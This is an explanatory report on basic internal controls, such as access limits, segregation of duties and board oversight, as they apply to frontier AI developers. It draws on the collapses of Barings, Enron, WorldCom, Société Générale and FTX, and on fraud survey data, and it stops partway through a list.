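# Basic internal controls and detailed rules in the governance of frontier AI developers

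## What are basic internal controls, and why compare them with detailed rules?

An internal control is a procedure inside an organisation that prevents, detects or corrects error and misconduct. For example, a restaurant may have one employee count the till and another take the cash to the bank, and a hospital may keep its morphine in a locked cabinet with a signing-out book. Some controls suit only one line of business, but a basic control is one that any organisation holding valuable assets needs, such as limited access to the assets, independent approval, board oversight and reliable records. Investigators of corporate collapses often find that these controls were missing or ignored. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which failed in November 2022, is a vivid example.

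Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A trained model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The major developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on testing for severe risks and responding to them. Lawmakers have begun to add detailed rules, which specify particular thresholds, tests, documents or procedures. In principle, a developer could satisfy many such rules while far too many employees could copy the weights, the board had no independent view of management, and nobody could reconstruct who had done what. Whether this describes actual developers is an open question, and answering it requires some terms from accounting.

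### The COSO framework

The standard American framework for internal control comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), a revision of its 1992 framework, defines internal control broadly as a process that the board, management and staff carry out to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. The operations objectives include protecting assets against loss.

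COSO divides the process into five components:

- The control environment is the setting in which everything else happens: standards of conduct, the assignment of authority, and a board that is independent of management and oversees it.
- Risk assessment is the work of identifying what could stop the organisation from meeting its objectives, including fraud and changes in the business.
- Control activities are the concrete actions, such as approvals, verifications and reconciliations.
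- Information and communication covers the records that people need in order to run the controls, and the channels that carry reports up, down and across the organisation.
- Monitoring activities are checks on the controls themselves, either continuous or at intervals.

These components are divided into 17 principles, and each relevant one must be both "present" and "functioning". A principle is present if it exists in the design of the system, and functioning if it still holds in daily operation. A company whose staff routinely ignore an excellent access policy meets only the first requirement. COSO doesn't prescribe a number of signatures or particular software. It leaves management and the board to judge how much control is enough, which works well if managers are honest but poorly if they are the source of the problem.

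The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, writes the internal control standards that federal agencies follow, and these have the same five components. Bodies outside the federal government may adopt them too, according to GAO's *The Green Book*.

In large organisations, much of the periodic checking falls to internal audit, a unit inside the company that tests its controls and reports to the board, independently of the managers it checks. Its work provides assurance, which is evidence from a checker inside or outside the company that a control exists and works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies internal audit to AI developers and sorts their controls into three layers. Model-level controls concern what the model can and will do. System-level controls include access to the weights,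 logging and incident response, while governance-level controls include board oversight and the decision to release a model. Basic controls belong mostly to the system and governance layers. These layers matter because, as the paper points out, model-level controls offer no protection against someone taking the weights.

### How a control fails

A preventive control, such as a lock, stops an unwanted event before it happens, while a detective control, such as a stock count, finds the event afterwards so that someone can correct it. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* tell managers to consider preventive controls first, because they generally make the best use of resources, and note that the value of a detective control depends on how quickly someone corrects the problem. Late discovery helps especially little when a thief can copy the asset, because nobody can recall a copied file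 the way a bank can sometimes reverse a transfer.

Controls also differ in how they break down. Take a rule that two people must approve any payment above $10,000.

1. The control may be absent: the company never adopted such a rule.
2. It may be badly designed. If nobody looks for split invoices, an employee can turn one bill for $12,000 into two for $6,000, and the control works exactly as written while the money leaves.
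3. It may exist on paper without operating, because the second approver signs without reading, or because the payment software never had the setting switched on.
4. Someone may override it, as when the chief executive tells the treasurer to send the money now and collect the signature later. Management override is the bypassing of an existing control by someone senior enough to do so.

Auditors classify these failures a little differently. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the American regulator of company auditors. *AS 2201*, its standard for checking financial controls, counts a missing control as a design flaw, and so does GAO. Keeping absence separate is useful here because the remedies differ. A company can fix an absent control by adopting one. Override is harder to fix because the control already exists but nobody is able to refuse the boss.

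Both problems are common. In Journal of Accountancy's *Lessons in internal control lapses from major fraud cases* (2026), forensic accountant Tammy Thomas cites research in which nearly one in five internal frauds involved override and more than half traced back to weak controls. Those figures cover insider fraud in general, so they don't directly measure what causes whole companies to fail.

Accountants call the most serious flaws in financial controls material weaknesses. Under the PCAOB standard, a flaw qualifies if it leaves a "reasonable possibility" that a significant misstatement will go uncaught. The term concerns financial reporting, so an auditor who finds no material weakness at an AI developer has said very little about who can copy its models.

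### One payment, and one copy of the weights

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can carry out, approve and record it. Suppose a company owes a supplier $40,000. The project manager who received the goods requests payment and attaches the invoice. A budget holder, who could not have made the request, checks the invoice against the order and the delivery note, then approves it. A treasury clerk, who can use the bank account but cannot approve anything, sends the money. A bookkeeper with no access to the bank account records the payment in the ledger. At the end of the month, a fifth person, who took no part in the earlier steps, reconciles the ledger with the bank statement.

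Each division blocks a particular theft. A manager who invents a supplier has to get the invoice past someone who will look for a delivery note. If the clerk sends money to a friend, the bank statement will show a payment that matches no approval. The bookkeeper could falsify the ledger but cannot take the cash that the false entry would hide. Stealing therefore requires an accomplice. GAO warns that segregation of duties reduces the risk of override but cannot rule out employees acting together.

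Letting one person handle all the steps removes the protection. One employee of the US State Department could create, approve and sign checks, and embezzled more than $650,000, as Thomas recounts in the Journal of Accountancy interview. At a charity that housed adults with disabilities, an employee who ran payroll, expense reimbursements and the books took almost $700,000 over ten years by doctoring receipts and keeping the board away from the records. Neither scheme was sophisticated. For organisations too small to split the work, GAO suggests compensating with extra reviews, random checks of transactions and periodic counts of assets.

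This logic also applies outside finance. GAO observes that the usual tests of a financial record, such as whether it is complete and accurate and whether the event really happened, can apply to any activity in an organisation. For example, suppose a researcher at a frontier AI developer wants the weights of an unreleased model on a second computing cluster to run an experiment there.

The researcher's request states the model, the destination, the purpose and an end date. Someone who is responsible for the security of the weights and has no stake in the experiment's deadline decides whether to approve it. The approver mainly checks whether the researcher needs the weights at all, because many experiments only require sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. This check applies the principle of least privilege, which is to give each person or program only the access that its task requires.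 If the researcher does need the weights, an infrastructure engineer or an automated transfer service copies them only to the named destination, and the researcher never holds credentials that would allow another copy. A logging system records who requested the copy, who approved it, what was moved and where, in a form that none of the people involved can edit. Later, someone who had no part in these steps lists every copy of the weights on the company's machines, compares the list with the approved requests, and has expired or unexplained copies deleted.

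The parallel is imperfect because stolen money is missing from the account, whereas stolen weights are still where they were. The company's bookkeeper can also check the ledger against the bank's records, but no outsider keeps a register of a model's copies. Reconciliation can therefore find an unaccounted-for copy on the developer's own machines but not one that has already left them, so the developer must rely more on prevention and logs. Both depend on the people who administer them. A single administrator who can grant access, make copies and delete log entries is in much the same position as the State Department employee with the checkbook.

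### What a law can require

California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains clear examples of detailed rules. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. With each new model, the developer must publish a report that includes the release date and the languages the model supports. The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. An example of a basic control is that nobody can copy the weights without another person's approval, and a log records every copy. The approval step is meant to prevent the copying, while the reporting deadline applies only after an incident has been discovered. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to the weights is a critical safety incident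 if it results in death or bodily injury, so an employee's quiet copying of a model would not start the 15-day clock if it had not yet caused harm.

Laws can require basic controls as well as detailed rules, and American law has long done so. The Securities Exchange Act, as published by the Federal Reserve, requires companies with registered securities to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls. Those controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorisation, that the company records them, that people have access to assets only as management has authorised, and that someone compares the records with the assets at reasonable intervals. These are nearly the same as the steps of the $40,000 payment, but the Act does not set the number of signatures. "Reasonable" means whatever would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs,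 and anyone who knowingly circumvents the controls breaks the law. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, in a section reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, added a requirement that management assess its financial controls every year.

It is unclear whether "assets" in the Exchange Act could include model weights. Lawyers already dispute how far the provision reaches. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC’s ‘Swiss Army statute’* argues that the provision's wording and history give little support to the broad jurisdiction the SEC asserts. It would be a mistake to assume that the provision already protects model weights.

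SB 53 also has provisions that don't fit neatly into either category. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against theft by insiders or outsiders and what internal governance it uses to carry out the framework. These provisions concern basic controls but let the developer choose how strong to make them. A law could instead specify in great detail who must approve each copy of the weights, which would make it a detailed rule about a basic control.

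Detailed rules make compliance easier to check and leave management less room to set itself a low standard. A regulator can see whether a report arrived within 15 days, but people can disagree about what counts as "reasonable assurance". California's legislature raised a similar concern when it found that developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient across the industry, and that mandatory, standardised reporting was necessary. The worry about detailed rules is that people come to treat completing the list as the whole job. Thomas describes employees who sign that they have understood a control without knowing what it is meant to catch.

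### Four claims to test

The suspicion that AI governance is repeating an old mistake combines four claims, and they can be true or false separately.

One claim is that past corporate collapses came mainly from failures of basic controls. Investigators' reports would support this if they traced the losses to unrestricted access, missing approvals, passive boards or unreliable records across a set of collapses that wasn't chosen to fit the claim. Companies that had sound controls but failed because of a bad bet or a market crash would count against it. Cases where someone overrode a control should be counted separately, since the control existed. The evidence also has a selection problem, because investigators rarely examine companies that had the same weaknesses and survived. If such survivors are common, weak controls explain less than the reports suggest.

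The claim about the law is that AI rules do little to address these controls. Testing it mostly means reading SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the White House accord of September 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the RAISE Act will require large developers to implement and publish their own frameworks from January 2027. These texts would support the claim if they omitted access, oversight and records, or only required developers to describe their controls in those areas. Binding minimum standards that somebody checks would count against it. Word counts would not settle the question, because the Exchange Act covers the whole subject in a few lines.

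This view also holds that the developers' own basic controls are weak. Evidence for that would include thefts by insiders, overly broad access, gaps in the logs and boards that management did not keep informed. The best evidence against it would be independent tests showing that the controls work. An absence of known thefts is poor evidence that they do. Under the PCAOB standard, for the same reason, an auditor who finds no misstatements may not infer from this that a control is effective, and has to test the control directly. Secrecy is equally poor evidence that controls are weak. Gomez and colleagues found little sign that assurance at these companies extends beyond narrow technical matters to governance and organisational controls, which leaves outsiders with little evidence either way.

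The most ambitious claim is that more detailed rules would cause basic controls to get worse. Supporting it would require evidence that controls deteriorated at some organisations after detailed rules arrived but held steady at similar organisations without them, and signs of why, such as security staff moving to paperwork. Finding that detailed rules improved controls, or had no effect on them, would count against the claim. The content of the rules also matters. If requirements about reporting formats drew attention away from access control but requirements about access control strengthened it, the problem would be which subjects lawmakers chose to regulate in detail.

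## What did investigators find inside companies that collapsed?

The claim that failures of basic controls caused past collapses has to be checked company by company. Investigators wrote long reports on Barings, Enron, WorldCom and FTX, which all collapsed, and on Société Générale, a French bank that lost billions to one trader but survived. Of the reports discussed below, the one on Barings came from a public inquiry. Enron's and WorldCom's boards commissioned reports on their own companies, Société Générale's inspectors examined their own bank, and the managers who took over FTX in bankruptcy wrote about the people they had replaced. Investigators with such ties to the company may be tempted to blame people who have already left.

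### Barings

Barings, a British merchant bank, failed in February 1995 because of trading at a small subsidiary in Singapore. The loss was £827 million on 27 February and £927 million by the time the last positions closed, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*.

Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore office, was supposed to earn small, fairly safe profits from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. What he actually did was this:

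1. In 1992 he opened an account numbered 88888, nominally for correcting trading errors, and had it left out of most of the reports that went to London.
2. He made large bets on Japanese markets and put the losing trades in this account, while the accounts that London could see showed profits.
3. The exchange demanded cash deposits as the bets grew. Leeson asked London for the money, and London sent it without matching the requests to trades it knew about.
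4. He bet more to recover his losses. Japanese shares fell after the Kobe earthquake of January 1995, and the losses ran out of control. Most of them date from 1995, and a quarter came on a single day.

Segregation of duties would have stopped this early. Leeson managed both the traders and the office that settled and recorded their trades, so he could decide how his own trades appeared in the books. A settlement manager who reported to London would have seen account 88888 within days. Staff in London could also have caught him by reconciling the cash they sent with the positions they thought the bank held.

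In 1994, Barings' internal auditors reported that Leeson's double role allowed him to override controls, and they recommended taking part of it away from him. Management had not properly done so when the bank failed. The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* described other warning signs that might have let managers limit the damage if they had paid attention.

A written rule at Barings Bank barred its trader Nick Leeson from holding large unhedged positions overnight. The rule failed because managers in London learned about his positions from Leeson himself. The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of the public inquiry in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Lord Eatwell, opening a House of Lords debate on the report, listed both Leeson's concealed trading and "a total management failure" among the causes of the collapse (Hansard,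 1995).

### Enron

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and its shares, once worth more than $60 billion, became almost worthless. That autumn, before the filing, the board had brought in William Powers, a law school dean, to lead an inquiry. *Report of the Special Investigation* (Powers, 2002) examined Enron's dealings with partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow.

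These partnerships bought assets that Enron wanted off its balance sheet, and Enron booked the sales as profit. An accounting threshold helped by letting Enron leave such entities out of its accounts. Enron then bought the assets back in five of seven such sales, sometimes within months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. The partnerships claimed a profit on each deal even when the asset seemed to have lost value. Enron also "insured" some of its investments with entities whose main asset was Enron stock, so the insurance became worthless when the stock fell. Enron overstated its earnings by almost $1 billion in roughly the year to September 2001. The deals channelled millions of dollars to Fastow and others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Schemes Reflect Culture, Report's Author Says*.

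Enron's code of conduct barred officers from sitting on both sides of a deal. This very old control would have stopped the scheme, but the board knowingly set it aside for Fastow. In its place, the chief accounting officer and the chief risk officer were to approve each transaction, and board committees were to review the deals every year. The officers did little to test whether the prices were fair, and the committees' reviews were short and superficial.

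Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, complained about the conflict of interest to the company's president in 2000 and moved to another job soon afterwards. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that the accounting could bring the company down. Lay had the law firm Vinson & Elkins look into her warning, although it had advised on some of the deals. Its review did not re-examine the accounting. Powers's committee later criticised the law firm and the auditors.

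CNN/Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes the committee that investigated Enron as blaming "failures at many levels by many people". This may have been a way for directors to spread the blame, though the details also reflect badly on the board. It's unclear whether sound controls would have saved Enron. They would not have made its poor investments any better, but they would have exposed them sooner and reduced investors' losses.

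### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telephone company, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. *Reports Link Ebbers to WorldCom Accounting Scandal* (Speer, 2003) put investors' losses from the stock collapse at an estimated $180 billion. Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) investigated the fraud for the board in *Report of Investigation*, and Richard Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, investigated it for the bankruptcy court.

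The fraud concerned line costs, the fees WorldCom paid other companies to carry its traffic. These made up about half of its expenses, according to Channel Futures' *WorldCom Execs Concealed Glut, Investigators Say*, and they were rising. Executives first raised earnings by drawing down reserves, the amounts set aside for expected bills. A merger with Sprint would have replenished the reserves, but regulators blocked it. Soon afterwards, WorldCom began recording line costs as capital items, as though it had bought equipment, according to The Register's (2002) report on Thornburgh's findings.

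Suppose a company pays $100 million for line capacity this year. If it correctly records the payment as an expense, this year's profit falls by $100 million. If it records the payment as an investment that will last ten years, this year's profit falls by only $10 million, so the company reports $90 million more profit than it should. WorldCom corrected its accounts by $3.8 billion in June 2002 and by about the same amount again soon after. The false or unsupported entries eventually totaled more than $9 billion.

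The accounting scheme at WorldCom was technically simple. Accounting staff made enormous entries, often after the quarter had ended and without supporting documents, because the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, wanted them. The people responsible for keeping the ledger accurate worked for Sullivan. Requiring approval of large manual entries from someone whose career he did not control would probably have stopped the scheme in its first quarter.

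Two of the accountants objected in 2000 and considered resigning, but Sullivan persuaded them to continue. The internal audit unit finally exposed the fraud. Its head, Cynthia Cooper, started looking into capital spending in the spring of 2002. Sullivan asked her to wait, but she went to the chairman of the board's audit committee, and within weeks the board had fired Sullivan. Her unit had spent most of its time on the efficiency of operations rather than on the accounts, which helps explain why the fraud took so long to uncover.

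Ordinary accounting rules already required WorldCom to record line costs as an expense, so nobody needed a new rule to see that the entries were wrong. As with Enron, honest accounting would not have fixed the business, because WorldCom had borrowed heavily and was paying for network capacity it couldn't use.

### Société Générale

In January 2008 Société Générale discovered that Jérôme Kerviel, a trader in Paris, had built up unauthorised bets of about €50 billion. Closing them cost the bank €4.9 billion, according to Deutsche Welle's *Report Slams French Bank's Management on Biggest-Ever Fraud* (2008). Unlike Leeson, Kerviel was fairly junior and did not run the office that processed his trades. The bank had separated these duties, so he had to deceive the staff in that office.

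1. He bet heavily on the direction of share indices, when his job allowed only small net positions.
2. He entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so that the bank's systems showed hardly any overall risk.
3. He chose fake trades that nobody would need to confirm for a while. According to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*, these included deals with a deferred start date and deals with a counterparty inside the bank.
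4. He cancelled them before anyone asked for confirmation and put others in their place. When control staff did ask, he invented explanations and, on seven occasions, used forged emails, as the bank's internal inspectors set out in Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008).

He may also have had help. According to the Mail & Guardian's *SocGen rogue trader may have had accomplice* (2008), the inspectors suspected that a trading assistant had registered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, but a criminal investigation prevented them from questioning the assistant. If they were right, this was the kind of collusion that segregation of duties cannot rule out.

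The bank would have caught Kerviel quickly if it had limited the total size of each trader's positions, without subtracting supposedly offsetting trades, or if it had confirmed every trade with the other party, including internal trades. Its written rules already forbade what he did, since his whole desk had a risk limit of €125 million.

Control staff and others raised dozens of queries about Jérôme Kerviel's trades at Société Générale over roughly eighteen months, and the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank in November 2007. Each time, someone accepted an explanation and closed the matter. The inspectors called his supervisors negligent and found that his direct boss had tolerated unauthorised positions. *Reports highlight SG weaknesses*, an article on Risk.net, describes a parallel review by the accounting firm PwC, which found that the bank's control staff had not kept pace with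 the growth in trading.

The inspectors also found that control staff had generally followed their procedures but had not identified the fraud before 18 January 2008. Staff did not systematically check anything beyond what the procedures required, and nobody asked why the same trader kept needing to explain himself. Of all these investigations, this one comes closest to supporting the worry that detailed rules make people less curious. It does not prove that the procedures had that effect, though. The inspectors also identified checks that the procedures should have contained, and a procedure for following up cancelled trades could have exposed Kerviel even if staff were not curious.

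### How FTX lost its customers' money

FTX let customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also owned 90% of Alameda Research, a firm that traded cryptocurrencies for its own profit, including on FTX. When FTX failed in November 2022, customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the fraud conviction in June 2026 (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*).

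The most detailed account of the mechanism is the *Amended Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2022) from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of derivatives markets. Its claims were allegations when the CFTC filed them, but the criminal case later established the core of them.

When FTX opened in 2019, it had no bank accounts of its own for customers' dollars, so it told customers to wire money to Alameda's accounts, some of which were in the name of a subsidiary called North Dimension. Alameda's staff then entered matching balances in FTX's internal ledger. Customers saw their deposits on the screen, but Alameda held the dollars together with its own money. FTX opened proper customer accounts in about August 2020 but left the earlier deposits with Alameda.

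Alameda could also take assets directly from the exchange by borrowing and then withdrawing them. FTX's software automatically sold other customers' positions when their losses came too close to the value of their collateral. At Bankman-Fried's direction, executives wrote an exemption for Alameda into the code. They also added a setting called "allow negative", which let Alameda trade with assets it didn't have. Once, when Alameda reached its borrowing limit, they raised the limit to tens of billions of dollars.

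*FTX's first interim report since bankruptcy reveals massive failures* (Hoffman, 2023) quotes the new management as saying that Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, exempted Alameda from automatic liquidation in July 2019 and opened up its withdrawals a week later, on 31 July. The same day, Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's".

Alameda put billions into investments that it could not sell quickly. When cryptocurrency prices crashed in the spring of 2022, its lenders wanted their money back, and Alameda repaid them with FTX customers' assets. By mid-year it owed FTX about $8 billion in ordinary currency, more than FTX had ever earned. Executives moved this debt to an account that did not carry Alameda's name, which Bankman-Fried later called "our Korean friend's account". In November a news site published details of Alameda's balance sheet,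 customers rushed to withdraw their money, and within days FTX had nothing left to pay them.

Alameda might well have gone bankrupt in the crash even with excellent controls, but its owners and lenders would then have borne the losses. The losses reached FTX's customers only because nobody kept the two companies' money separate. Two ordinary controls would have prevented that: requiring someone independent of Alameda to approve any change to its limits, and checking daily what FTX owed its customers against what it held.

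Written rules forbade all of this. FTX told customers in its terms of service that their digital assets remained theirs and could not be loaned to FTX. In August 2021, two years after the exemption was added to the code, its Bahamian affiliate adopted a good and quite detailed policy on safeguarding assets. In it, the affiliate promised to keep customers' money in separate accounts, never to use it to finance the company's own operations, and to require two senior signatories on every customer account.

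### Who was in charge at FTX

John Ray, a specialist in corporate failures who had managed Enron's bankruptcy, became chief executive of FTX on 11 November 2022. Six days later, in *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*, Ray (2022) told the court that in more than 40 years he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. He added that nearly every failure he had worked on involved some defect in internal controls. His testimony is useful evidence about past collapses, although his job brings him only to companies that have already failed.

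Bankman-Fried, Singh and Gary Wang, the chief technology officer, ran nearly everything. All three were in their twenties or early thirties, and Bankman-Fried made the final decisions. One executive told the new management that if a bus hit Singh, "the whole company would be done", and that the same was true of Wang. Ray found that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting, and the interim report of April 2023 called board oversight "effectively non-existent".

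A private key is a secret code that controls a cryptocurrency holding, so anyone who copies it can take the money. Bankman-Fried and Wang controlled access to the main businesses' digital assets. Ray found that FTX had used an unsecured group email account as the master login for its private keys and other sensitive data worldwide. Prudent exchanges keep most of their holdings offline, but FTX kept virtually everything connected to the internet. The new managers found keys to one store of more than $100 million in unencrypted text, according to The Block, and one person's key was enough to move many holdings. In the rare cases where FTX required several keys, it stored them all in the same place, CoinGeek reported. On the day of the bankruptcy filing, an intruder stole about $432 million.

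This part of the story is closest to the problem of protecting model weights, although stealing a key at least leaves a visible trace, because the currency moves on a public ledger.

Some or all of the important companies in the FTX group lacked a chief financial officer, a chief risk officer, a controller or a head of internal audit, and the group had no dedicated department for financial risk, audit or treasury. It could not produce a complete list of its bank accounts or employees. Fifty-six of its companies prepared no financial statements. Two parts of the group had audited accounts for 2021, but John Ray, who became chief executive when FTX filed for bankruptcy, told the court not to rely on them.

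**Approvals and records.** FTX employees asked for payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with personalised emojis. *FTX execs 'joked internally' about losing track of millions in assets* (Daniel, 2023) quotes the interim report's finding that transfers in the tens of millions of dollars went through this way, with informal records or none. An emoji can be a valid approval if the right person gives it and the system keeps it, but these came from a miscellaneous group of supervisors, and Bankman-Fried often used apps that deleted messages after a short time and encouraged employees to do the same. Alameda's books showed loans of $1 billion to Bankman-Fried and $543 million to Singh. John J. Ray III, the new chief executive, told Congress that nearly 500 investments lacked complete documentation (*Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III*, 2022). Bankman-Fried knew about the state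 of the records. He wrote "such is life" in an internal message about Alameda sometimes finding $50 million that it had lost track of.

At least two people at FTX raised concerns about how the business was run. Brett Harrison, the president of FTX's American exchange, argued with Bankman-Fried and Singh about delegation, management structure and hiring. They cut his bonus drastically, and a company lawyer told him to apologise. He refused and resigned. A newly hired lawyer discovered that Alameda was using the North Dimension account to send money to FTX customers, and raised concerns about Alameda's lack of controls. The company fired the lawyer. Ray believed that many employees, including some senior executives, knew nothing about the missing money, so there may have been few others who could have objected.

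The interim report is limited in that Ray's team was trying to recover money for creditors and, because of the criminal case, had not interviewed Singh, Wang or Alameda's chief executive, Caroline Ellison. But it agrees with the regulator's complaint on the central facts, and the appeals court found that Bankman-Fried had falsified business records while using FTX as a "personal piggy bank".

Bankman-Fried has since argued that FTX was always solvent. Some of its investments did rise greatly in value, especially a stake in the AI developer Anthropic, and helped to repay customers. The court did not accept this as a defence, as White explains in an account of the appeal. Customers had agreed only to have FTX hold their assets, so betting with their money was dishonest even if the investments later gained value.

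One business in the group, LedgerX, had working controls, while others had hardly any. LedgerX was a derivatives exchange registered with the CFTC, and FTX's American arm bought it in October 2021. It kept separate bank accounts and, according to the CFTC, properly separated customers' assets throughout, although the CFTC was in effect vouching for a company it supervised. Wang could reach the code and ledgers of the American spot exchange but not those of LedgerX. Ray found LedgerX solvent on the information he had. Regulation may explain why LedgerX did better, but it had been independent until a year before the collapse and probably brought its controls with it. A licence alone was not enough, since the American spot exchange held several and still turned out to have a shortfall.

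### The five cases compared

The table below rates six controls in each case as *working*, *overridden* or *absent*. A control counts as working if it blocked or exposed the misconduct, however late. It counts as overridden if it existed but someone senior bypassed it, waived it or ordered others to ignore it. Otherwise it counts as absent, a category that includes controls that existed only on paper or were too weak to block or expose the misconduct. Barings' internal audit counts as absent because it never found account 88888, although it gave a good warning. "Access to assets" includes access to the accounts and ledgers that the scheme depended on, and "records" means the controls meant to keep entries true and complete. "Response to warnings" covers only warnings that came before the discovery.

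Some of these marks are debatable. At FTX, nobody had built proper controls over the private keys, but customers' accounts had limits, which executives removed for Alameda. Alameda withdrew money through that exemption, so access counts as overridden. At Enron, the board's waiver for Fastow counts as an override of segregation of duties because it put him on both sides of a deal. Segregation counts as working at Société Générale because other people checked the trades, so Kerviel had to keep inventing fake ones, and one of these eventually led to his discovery.

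| Case | Access to assets | Segregation of duties | Board challenge | Records | Independent checking | Response to warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Absent | Absent | Absent | Overridden | Absent | Absent |
| Enron | Absent | Overridden | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| WorldCom | Overridden | Overridden | Absent | Overridden | Working | Absent |
| Société Générale | Absent | Working | Absent | Absent | Working | Absent |
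| FTX | Overridden | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

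## Which basic controls failed most often?

Five famous cases can't show which controls usually fail, because people chose to study them for their large losses. Several larger studies can help, although they cover very different problems, from a clerk padding invoices to a bank failing.

### Fraud by insiders

The largest study is *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose members investigate fraud for a living. It covers occupational fraud, which is fraud that people commit against their own employer. ACFE asked its members to describe the largest such case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, which came from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, so a typical case was far smaller than a corporate collapse.

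Examiners also picked the main control weakness behind each fraud. They chose a lack of internal controls in 33% of cases, an override of existing controls in 19% and a lack of management review in 18%. Poor tone at the top and incompetent overseers each accounted for 7%, and a lack of independent checks or audits for 4%. If missing reviews and missing checks count as absent controls, then absent controls account for 55% of cases, almost three times as many as override. But "lack of internal controls" is a vague answer, which an examiner could choose because one clerk handled every step of a payment or because nobody locked the stockroom.

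The 19% figure probably overstates management override, which only someone senior can commit. Examiners blamed override in about a fifth of cases at every rank, including cases where the culprit was an ordinary employee who couldn't order anyone to ignore a control. ACFE's category presumably also includes people who found a way around a control.

ACFE also took 18 controls and compared the median loss at victims that had each control with the median loss at victims that lacked it:

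| Control | Median loss without it | Median loss with it | Difference | Victims that had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | $186,000 | $84,000 | 55% | 71% |
| Proactive data monitoring | $150,000 | $70,000 | 53% | 49% |
| Code of conduct | $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% | 88% |
| Surprise audits | $149,000 | $74,000 | 50% | 44% |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $128,000 | $65,000 | 49% | 27% |
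| Formal fraud risk assessments | $150,000 | $80,000 | 47% | 51% |
| Fraud training for managers | $150,000 | $84,000 | 44% | 66% |
| Fraud training for employees | $141,000 | $85,000 | 40% | 67% |
| Employee support programs | $125,000 | $80,000 | 36% | 63% |
| External audit of financial statements | $150,000 | $100,000 | 33% | 83% |
| Internal audit department | $150,000 | $100,000 | 33% | 80% |
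| Hotline | $150,000 | $100,000 | 33% | 73% |
| External audit of financial controls | $150,000 | $100,000 | 33% | 72% |
| Management certification of accounts | $148,000 | $100,000 | 32% | 76% |
| Anti-fraud policy | $126,000 | $90,000 | 29% | 65% |
| Independent audit committee | $125,000 | $100,000 | 20% | 69% |
| Dedicated fraud team | $125,000 | $100,000 | 20% | 54% |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $108,000 | $100,000 | 7% | 14% |

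These differences don't measure how much each control saves. Victims with employee support programs lost 36% less, but the frauds against them lasted just as long as frauds elsewhere, a median of 12 months. It's hard to see how such a program would limit a theft without shortening it. More likely, employers that offer one also tend to have many of the other controls, which could explain the smaller losses. The same doubt applies to codes of conduct, which 95% of the larger victims had but only 57% of those with fewer than 100 employees.

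The table includes only organisations that suffered fraud, so it leaves out any whose controls prevented fraud altogether. Its figures measure how much the culprits took, not how often people attempted fraud. The list of 18 controls also omits segregation of duties and limits on access to assets, two of the controls that matter most for protecting model weights.

Owners and executives committed only 16% of the frauds, but their median loss was $475,000, against $125,000 for managers and $50,000 for employees. Their frauds also lasted longer before anyone caught them, with a median of 23 months against 8 for employees. Part of the gap in losses arises because ACFE counts the whole misstatement as the loss in accounting frauds, which executives commit more often than others do. Examiners blamed poor tone at the top in 20% of the cases involving owners or executives, about as often as they blamed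 overriding controls.

About half of the frauds involved more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 for people acting alone and $324,000 for groups of three or more. The larger losses fit the warning that segregation of duties can't rule out collusion, though groups may also attempt bigger thefts.

**How the frauds were discovered.** Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, and management review 13%. More than half of the tips came from employees, the group that whistleblower laws mainly protect, and about a third came from customers and vendors. External auditors were the first to detect no more than 3% of the frauds, although 83% of the victims had their accounts audited. Such audits have other purposes, so this doesn't necessarily mean the auditing was bad, but a clean audit is weak evidence that nobody is stealing.

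### Why survivors have to be counted

Larger failures might have different causes. Atkins, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, in *Roads to Ruin*, a 2011 study from Cass Business School in London, examined 18 case studies of corporate crises that included explosions, product recalls, computer failures and frauds. They looked past the immediate trigger of each crisis for weaknesses that had made the company vulnerable, and sorted these into seven groups:

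- directors who lacked the skill to understand the business or to control its executives
- boards that paid less attention to risk than to reward
- poor leadership on ethics and culture
- information that did not reach the people who needed it
- excessive complexity
- badly designed incentives
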